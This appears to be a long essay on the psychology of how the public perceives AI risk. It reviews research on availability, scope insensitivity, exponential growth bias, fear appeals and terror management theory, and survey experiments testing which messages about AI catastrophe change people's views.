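Yudkowsky also relied on a well-known study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which had people compare pairs of causes of death and say which killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85 percent more than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of students knew this. Members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers chose as especially well-informed citizens, did little better, at 23 percent. People seemed to overestimate dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as those from asthma. Newspapers gave dramatic deaths far more space, so the researchers suspected that news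 coverage was distorting people's judgment.

The link to the news now looks doubtful. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three, but people reliably overestimated those deaths only in the original study, and the combined data pointed to no such bias. People seemed to rely on deaths among those they knew rather than on the news. Similarly, *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) found that recalling known cases was one of two mechanisms that best matched people's judgments. Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked causes of death, so the analysis could have missed subtler distortions.

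If people judge AI in the same way, a neighbour's encounter with a cloned voice should affect them more than a month of headlines. Nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover, so the danger would seem remote however often the news covered it. This is a guess, though, because most of the causes of death in these studies, unlike an AI takeover, kill people every year.

### When stories exaggerate a danger

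Availability can also make people too afraid. Tversky and Kahneman write that an accidental nuclear war seems more likely to people after they have watched a film about one. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring up *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case, a mistake he calls "generalization from fictional evidence".

Detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely. Yudkowsky describes an experiment with business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they were willing to pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the whole trip. The last policy covers everything in the other two, but a bomb on a particular flight is easier to picture than "terrorism" at some point in the trip.

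AI researchers did something similar in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where their median probability was higher for a catastrophe caused by loss of control than for one with any AI-related cause. Campaigners who write detailed takeover scenarios may therefore persuade people for a bad reason, which is that added detail makes a takeover seem more likely. Availability can't settle whether the public worries too much or too little, because sceptics can use it to dismiss frightened people and campaigners can use it to dismiss calm ones, however dangerous AI is.

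### Experience and description

People treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who read the odds of a gamble tend to give small probabilities too much weight. In experiments that Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev published in 2004, this tendency seemed to disappear when people learned the odds by sampling the outcomes themselves.

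Sampling can also lead people to give rare events too little weight, because a small sample often contains none. Suppose a river has a 1 percent chance of a severe flood each year. The chance of seeing no severe flood in 40 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. About two-thirds of people who have lived there that long have therefore never seen one, and if they trust their own experience they will think it can't happen. The remaining third may overestimate the risk. A resident who has seen one flood in 40 years might put the yearly chance at 2.5 percent.

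Many people have used a chatbot hundreds of times and seen nothing worse than a wrong answer. This teaches them a good deal about chatbots but little about a far more capable system. Experience can't help people judge the risk of extinction, since everyone alive belongs to a species that has survived so far. They have to rely on descriptions, which lack the agreed odds given in laboratory experiments. Those experiments suggest that "a 5 percent chance" may sound like more than 5 percent to a reader, but they don't show how people judge that number when nothing of the kind has happened in their lifetime.

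### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels, whether in time, in place or because it would happen to other people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite research identifying it as one reason people fail to act on climate change. They also cite two surveys in which most of the people who expected humanity to die out thought it would take at least 500 years. People who think a danger is that far off have little reason to want money spent on it this year.

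People who expect human extinction in the distant future may still see some chance of it happening much sooner. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 3.1 percent of respondents expected extinction within 100 years. But in the paper's own surveys of Americans, about three-quarters put the chance within a century at 1 percent or more, and the median was 5 percent. People asked when humanity will die out give the date they think most likely, but asking for the chance within a century makes them consider earlier extinction even if they think it unlikely.

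Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an AI takeover is hard to relate to because it resembles nothing people have lived through. They contrast it with nuclear war, which the television film *The Day After* depicted in 1983, when many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The contrast is plausible, but nuclear weapons had also destroyed two real cities, so the comparison doesn't show how much unfamiliarity matters by itself.

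### Growth that keeps doubling

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period, an error called exponential growth bias. For example, if something doubles every four months, someone who sees the first doubling might expect it to grow by that same amount every four months, and so underestimate its later growth.

| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
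|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Straight line from the first doubling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

After two years, the quantity has grown 64-fold (2⁶), while the straight line predicts sevenfold growth. The two are still close at eight months, so the person has little reason to doubt her forecast until it is badly wrong. Updating the forecast only partly corrects the error. If she draws a new line at month 20 from the latest four months of growth, she will predict 48 times the starting amount for month 24, which is still a quarter too low.

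Tversky and Kahneman found a similar error with multiplication. They gave Israeli high school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median answer was 512. Students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250, presumably because the first few steps produce larger numbers. The correct answer is 40,320. This product grows even faster than a doubling quantity, but people probably underestimate both in a similar way, by calculating a few steps and extrapolating from them.

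Trippenbach and colleagues say that exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, affects even highly educated people who know about it. They think the bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, especially forecasts in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, but they offer no experiment connecting it to opinions about AI. People may also have good reasons to doubt such forecasts, because exponential growth always ends eventually, and a 64-fold gain on some measure of AI does not make AI 64 times as dangerous. The bias matters most for people who accept that the doubling will continue but still prepare as if growth were linear.

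### Why more victims add little

Yudkowsky reports an experiment from 1993 in which researchers told people that birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, a second read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered 10 percent more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

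The most widely accepted explanation of this scope insensitivity is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and how they feel about it determines how much they offer to pay. Two other explanations are that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, and that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and give that figure whatever the question. All three predict roughly the same answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Participants also didn't compare the numbers, and someone who reads only "20,000 birds" may have no idea whether that is a lot.

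The effect extends to human lives, though not always so strongly. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay only four times as much to reduce the risk of death from drinking water when that risk was 600 times as high ($15.23 rather than $3.78). The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but added, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." If other people can't either, a warning that AI could kill everyone may move them little more than a warning that it could kill a million.

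### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Schubert and colleagues tested whether people consider extinction uniquely bad. They asked 257 Britons to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this question, thought the second difference was far greater, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but extinction would end its future.

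Only 23 percent agreed with Parfit. Other participants, chosen at random, answered different versions of the question. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | Britons who found the second gap greater | Americans who found the second gap greater |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
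| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The researchers conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future. The evidence for neglect of the future is stronger, because the reminder and the wonderful future both raised the share a good deal in both countries. The evidence that sympathy for the victims matters is weaker, because the sterility version had no clear effect among Americans. In the wonderful-future version, humanity also recovers from the 80 percent catastrophe, so some of that version's effect may come from removing doubt about recovery.

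I would not call the majority's answer a bias. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more, so the first gap is four times as large if only deaths count. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give people who would otherwise never be born. Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 86 percent judged the second gap greater without any reminder. Campaigners who expect "extinction" to sound far worse than "billions dead" probably overestimate how many people share their view.

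### From belief to priority

In a 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 5 percent, but said the chance would have to reach 30 percent for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. In China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent. The questions covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

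The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to make preventing it the top priority, then asked the same about human extinction. This comparison, which the bird study did not offer, lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent. But these people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than a control group did.

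Teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes worked no better. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, 85 percent of participants solved at least two of three practice problems, but trained and untrained people had the same priorities. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower among trained people, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent among untrained people.

Coleman and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 (put the other issues first) to +3 (put extinction first), the untrained group in this experiment averaged −0.68, while the control group in the city experiment averaged +0.54. The two experiments took place two months apart and used much the same scale. The gap may be due to different samples or to the questions that came before. If the earlier questions caused it, priorities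 are easier to change than one would infer from the failed lessons.

Another explanation for low priority is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new worry makes them less concerned about older ones. The evidence is mixed. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change.

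People may be able to worry about a new danger without worrying less about others, even though they can't make every issue a top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A ranking forces people to put one issue below another even if they worry about both, so low rankings for AI are not evidence that people have no capacity left to worry about it.

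### Relying on other people's judgment

When a question is hard and time is short, it is often sensible to ask an expert. Simon lists dividing decisions among specialists as one of the main ways people cope with bounded rationality. Passengers board a plane without checking the engineering, and they would gain nothing by checking it. A citizen who defers to researchers she trusts about AI may be reasoning better than one who spends a weekend on the arguments and trusts her own conclusion.

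Deferring to experts works less well when they disagree, as they do about AI, because people then have to judge the experts. Experts can also be far too confident. Yudkowsky describes seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

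Specialists also tend to see problems from their own field. When Simon and a colleague had business executives read about a troubled company, the sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, and the manufacturing executives found one of internal organisation. A citizen who asks a cybersecurity expert about AI may likewise hear mostly about hacking. Asking people from several fields works better, though it takes longer.

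People without an expert to ask can look at how others are reacting. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent left to report it. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did. Voters and their government may likewise each see that the other is calm about AI and conclude that there is no emergency.

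## Does fear make people act or turn away?

People judge a danger partly by how it makes them feel, and they easily put off dealing with one that makes them feel nothing. Some campaigners therefore try to frighten their audience about AI, while others worry that frightened people will stop listening.

### Feelings as a guide to risk

People who use the affect heuristic judge something's risks and benefits by how it makes them feel. Those who like nuclear power, for example, tend to call it useful and safe, while those who dislike it tend to say the opposite. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes this inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit as common across technologies. Real risks and benefits, however, often go together, because few people would put up with a dangerous technology that did nothing for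 them.

In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether feelings produce this pattern. They gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing new about the risk.

Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that people who see more social value in AI tend to see less social risk in it. This is a problem for anyone who warns about AI, since its benefits and dangers often have the same source. A doctor delighted with software that reads scans may struggle to believe that its successors could be a threat.

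Brauner and colleagues had 1,100 Germans rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person saw 15 of the 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96 percent of the differences in how positively people rated the statements, and benefit was the stronger predictor. The figure is high partly because the analysis used each statement's average rating, which hides disagreement between individuals, and because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing. But the stronger link with benefit suggests that campaigners who talk only about risk leave out much of what shapes people's opinion of AI.

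George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch proposed the "risk as feelings" hypothesis in 2001. They argued that when people's feelings about a risk conflict with their calculation of it, the feelings often decide what they do. For example, a passenger who knows that flying is safe may still grip the armrest. Feelings respond strongly to how vivid and close a danger is, but only weakly to how probable it is.

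An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee shows that people can respond only weakly to probability. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent. For the loss of $20, which evokes much less feeling, the median answers were $1 and $18.

If fear of AI works like fear of a shock, a frightened person will feel much the same whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent. The long dispute among experts about the probability would then make little difference to her, or to someone who feels no fear.

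### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic and his colleagues also studied why some dangers feel worse than others that kill as many people. In a 1978 study described in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, people rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether the risk was voluntary, new or catastrophic. The researchers then used factor analysis to group ratings that rose and fell together. Across studies of this kind, two of the main groups were "dread" and "unknown", or unfamiliarity.

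According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, people dread a hazard that seems fatal, involuntary, unfair, hard to control and dangerous to future generations. They find a hazard unfamiliar if they cannot observe it, know little about it and expect its effects to be delayed.

An AI takeover would seem to score very high on both of Slovic's dimensions, while a homework chatbot would not, since its users choose it freely and see what it does. Because both are called "AI", it is hard to place AI as a whole on his map.

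The best recent data come from *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), which collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. A dimension much like dread had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people found something. Unfamiliarity was less distinct as a separate dimension, because newness and lack of knowledge were related to dread at least as closely as to the second dimension. Even a precise score for "artificial intelligence" on these scales would reveal little about fear of losing control of it, because the score would average people's views of chatbots with their views of an AI takeover.

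People can also dread something without expecting it to happen. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* points out that people greatly dread nuclear war but think it fairly unlikely. Existential risk from AI may be similar, which would help explain why most Americans say they are concerned about human survival when a pollster asks, but few rank AI among their top issues. Researchers at the University of Zurich likewise found that people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a threat to humanity.

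### One victim and eight billion

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for the way survivors of Hiroshima shut off their feelings amid mass death. Slovic uses it for a more ordinary failure, in which people feel less for each victim as the number grows. This idea fits the case of the birds drowning in oil ponds, where people offered almost the same amount whether 2,000 or 200,000 died.

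In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people donate more after reading about one person in need or after reading statistics. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Another group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average donation by 40 percent.

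The effect now looks less reliable than it did. A later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found only a small average advantage for a single identified victim. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the work of Small and her co-authors with about 1,000 people and found no evidence of the effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about present harms, see a similar effect in the public response to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide the press linked to his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until they rose when such stories appeared in late August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through years of expert warnings.

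A search is evidence of curiosity, not of a wish for new laws. Raine's death also differs from extinction in more than the number of victims, because it had already happened and any parent can imagine it. A warning about extinction has no identifiable victim like Rokia. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests illustrating the risks through individual people, but adds that this can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

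### When a threat moves people

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students talks about dental hygiene that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. The mildest talk changed their habits most, with a net 36 percent following more of the advice, compared with 8 percent after the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes the reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified, in which frightened people might stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or forget the message and play down the threat.

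Later theories tried to predict when this would happen. According to the most influential one, the extended parallel process model, people's response to a threat depends on whether they believe they can do anything about it. This belief, called efficacy, has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to take it. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the model, people with high efficacy try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while people with low efficacy try to control their fear by avoiding the message or denying the threat.

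Suppose Marta, the nurse, reads a leaflet about a dangerous strain of flu. She learns that a vaccine works and that she can get it at her hospital on Thursday, so she goes. Then she reads a leaflet about superintelligence that ends with "write to your representative". She can write the letter, but she doubts it will change anything, and she has a night shift. The model predicts that she will decide the danger is exaggerated.

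The largest test of such theories is by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*. They combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in all, and compared those who got a frightening message with those who got a less frightening one or none. They measured the effect as

*d* = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores vary. The outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged where a study had more than one.

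| Messages | Effect (*d*) | 95 percent interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group ended up closer to the message's position than 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

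The results support a weak version of the theory. Messages worked better when they told people they could do something, but messages that didn't still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. The most frightening messages did not do clearly worse than moderately frightening ones, although the dental talks had suggested they would. The difference was −0.05, but with only 21 samples it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

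*Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis, supports the stronger claim that a threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high (*d* = 0.31). It included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. The two analyses may disagree because opinions are easier to change than habits. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccination and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

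Nearly all of this evidence concerns people protecting their own health, so it may not carry over to a danger that only governments and companies can reduce. One small 1965 experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection varied who was under threat. The effect was 0.84 for a threat to the listener's family, 0.01 for a threat to the nation and −0.52 for a threat to the listener. Each number comes from fewer than 30 people, so these results could easily be noise, but fear for oneself and fear for everyone may work differently.

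AI campaigners also find it harder to convince people that an action would work (response efficacy) than that they are able to take it (self-efficacy). Anyone can sign a petition, but it is much less obvious that petitions lead to laws, or that the laws would work. Telling people how easy it is to take part may therefore address the wrong doubt. A later meta-analysis found that adding information about self-efficacy did not make frightening messages more effective.

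### Do people refuse to think about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues are more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. They argue that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, and that people defend themselves by dismissing the message. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

Their argument relies on terror management theory, which American psychologists proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the knowledge that they will die would terrify people if they had no defences against it. They first push the thought away. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they cling to their self-esteem and their culture's values, which offer a kind of symbolic immortality.

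In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. Everyone then rates two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Hundreds of published experiments seemed to confirm such effects, and a 2010 meta-analysis estimated the average effect at 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large.

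Larger and more careful tests have not found the effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated a classic experiment in 21 American laboratories with 2,220 people. About half of the laboratories followed detailed advice from experts on the theory, including some of the original researchers, and the others designed their own version. Neither group found the effect. The overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17, which includes zero. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) found no effect on patriotism among 101 Norwegian students or 784 Americans.

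Defenders of the theory can point out that *Many Labs 4* used data collected around the 2016 presidential election, when feelings about America may have been unusual. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff concede this in a shorter account of the study, and also that one of the original researchers would not have run it then. Defenders can also cite a psychologist who has long argued with them but reports that his laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times. But an effect that several hundred experiments found so easily should not depend on the year of the study.

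These failures do not directly refute Trippenbach and colleagues. The experiments measured patriotism after a reminder of death, whereas the claim about AI is that people push away the message itself. People could do that even if the reminder did not make them more patriotic.

*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people push thoughts of death away at first. In 22 laboratories, people wrote about either death or dental pain and then did a word task. In one version they filled in missing letters, and could turn "COFF_ _" into "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, 0.17 more on average out of a possible six. These words were more common straight after the writing than after a delay, the opposite of what we would expect if people pushed thoughts of death away at first.

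Tannenbaum and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because 89 of their samples received messages that explicitly mentioned death. They tested three predictions that other researchers had drawn from terror management theory about when mentioning death would help or hurt, and found support for none of them.

One result from Tannenbaum and colleagues does give some support to Trippenbach and colleagues. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these as no different because the intervals around them overlap slightly. But the gap is 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.15, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The messages came from different experiments on different subjects, though, and both kinds worked on average. At most, this suggests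 that mentioning death weakens a message at first, not that most people can't engage with it.

People may ignore warnings of extinction simply because, for example, they find them implausible or see nothing they could do. They don't seem to find the subject unbearable, since nearly everyone answered Quinnipiac's question about human survival.

### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

A master's student at the University of Oxford directly tested the effect of fear in messages about AI in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One covered only the dangers, a hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to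 hope.

She then asked people how the article had made them feel and how large and how likely they thought the risks were. She also asked whether they supported a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and whether they supported a six-month pause in some AI development. Finally, she asked whether they intended to read more about the risks or talk to someone about them.

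The frightening article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 percent of those who read the frightening article rated existential risk at 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 7-percentage-point difference in top ratings has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it is probably real.

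Readers of each of the three articles supported a federal agency more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found what they read more credible than readers of the frightening one did, and they had more faith that regulation would work. These two beliefs seem to explain at least part of the hopeful article's effect on support. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to want regulation.

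The frightening article raised support for the pause most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support it. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want a pause. Both the frightening and the hopeful article also made people slightly more willing to read about the risks or discuss them, rather than less.

The results fit the weak version of fear appeal theory. A frightening article worked without offering much of a remedy, but belief in the remedy mattered for support of regulation. Republicans in the sample saw more risk from AI than Democrats did, yet supported regulation less. Greater fear of AI won't necessarily make people who distrust federal agencies want a new one.

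This experiment alone is not a sound basis for a campaign. It used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. The student randomised which article people read, but not how they felt, so people who already worried about AI may have both felt more fear and wanted more regulation. She also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes it more likely that some findings are due to chance, and she warns readers to treat them with caution. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether they still felt the same a week later or did anything about it.

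### Is it fair to frighten people?

Even if fear works, campaigners may have reasons not to use it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* mentions the ethical objection that fear campaigns deliberately frighten people to persuade them. This objection is weaker for smoking than for AI, because the evidence that cigarettes kill is overwhelming, while researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost certain.

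How much fear is proportionate depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, people tend not to worry seriously about a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, while most find a chance of one in a thousand or one in a hundred unacceptable. If the chance of extinction from AI is 5 percent over a century, with the same risk every year, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 1 in 2,000, which is close to the level most people reject. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance over a century is only 0.01 percent, and a campaign that keeps people awake at night does more harm than the risk justifies.

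People can't judge from their fear which of these cases they are in, because fear hardly responds to probability. That is a good reason for anyone giving a frightening warning to say how likely they think the danger is and that other experts disagree.

But calm and hopeful messages can mislead too. The Oxford student's hopeful article left readers with a lower sense of risk than her frightening one, although both described the same dangers. An AI company that promises cures for disease and leaves out what could go wrong also appeals to emotion. If the danger is serious, some fear is appropriate, and a campaigner who hides her alarm misleads people about what she believes.

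A frightening message about AI seems fair if the speaker believes it, admits that the risk is disputed and offers the audience something to do that could plausibly help. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which limited its effect, so admitting the dispute might weaken the message less than campaigners may expect.

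## Which messages about AI risk change minds?

Researchers who study public attitudes to science use the term "deficit model" for the idea that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, so teaching them the facts should change their minds. Scientists and officials originally used the model to explain why the public was too afraid of new technology, such as nuclear power. People who warn about AI use it to explain the opposite reaction when they assume that the public is too calm about AI because it knows too little.

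### Do better-informed people side with experts?

People who know more about science tend to view it slightly more favourably. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Each survey quizzed people on facts, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they don't), and asked what they thought of science or of particular technologies. After allowing for age, sex and education, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz were only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. Roughly, someone who knows more science than 84 percent of the population would be more favourable than 53 percent of it.

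The strength of the link between knowledge and views depended on the subject. It was 0.14 between general knowledge and views of science as a whole, and about zero between general knowledge and views of genetically modified food. The link for genetically modified food rose to about 0.07 when the quiz covered biology and genetics, so facts seem to matter more when they concern the technology in question. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues extended this work to poorer countries and found a positive link in most places.

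These small links don't show that teaching people science changes their views, because people who already like science may learn more of it. Some of the earlier research that Allum and colleagues review suggests that knowledge makes opinions firmer and more consistent, whether those opinions are positive or negative. The deficit model also works only if experts share a view that the public can move toward, and they have no shared view on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

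Facts about AI could even make people less worried. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers gave 250 Americans one of five short definitions of AI, all describing it as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data. About a fifth said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people less likely to think of AI as sentient. That is a better understanding of AI, but people who see it as pattern-finding software may find it harder to believe that it could escape human control.

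The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, then tested longer messages on 7,867 adults. One message compared AI to an amplifier that turns up any bias in its data. The institute now advises campaigners to talk less about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and more about how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This advice may not apply to warnings about extinction, because all the messages in the surveys were about understanding AI and its biases. The surveys also ended in March 2023, when most people had little experience with chatbots.

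### What a short text can do

One sentence about AI barely changes opinions. In an early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some Americans read that AI could solve many of the world's problems and others read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 percent among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55 percent among those who read the alarming one, and 58 percent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

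Longer texts have larger effects. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, experience, and innovation* that Americans' concern about AI varies with factors including their trust in science and their experience with chatbots. In May 2024, they tested whether an article could change such views by randomly assigning about 1,700 people to read one of two mock news articles of roughly 400 words. One described AI bringing better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same subjects but stressed errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

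On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's impact by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The risk article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The benefit article did not reduce support for regulation.

The comparison with the control group is flawed, though, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so more careless respondents may have stayed in it. Comparing the two article groups avoids most of this problem. Their expectations differed by 1.2 points, which is large for a few minutes of reading.

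The risk article also made readers less confident that science can overcome almost any problem, and more inclined to think that science creates new ones. Campaigners who cite scientists to warn about AI could therefore weaken the scientific authority they rely on.

Those articles dealt mostly with everyday harms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included a more alarming text, a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One passage warned that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They gave the packet to 100 Americans, questioned them before and after the reading, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test.

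These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and they lost some confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their results for AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not. Their results for safety testing were 37 times as likely. A large Bayes factor means a change almost certainly happened, but the change could still be small.

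The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet made people more worried about losing control of AI, perhaps because there were so few readers. To avoid repetition, the researchers also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing the second time, so a change in the answers might be due to the new questions. The result on AI's effect on society is the most trustworthy of the three because they repeated that question word for word.

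The experiment mainly tested whether anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, affects what people believe. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to almost every answer. Campaigners should therefore probably spend more time on what they claim than on whether to write that an AI "wants" something.

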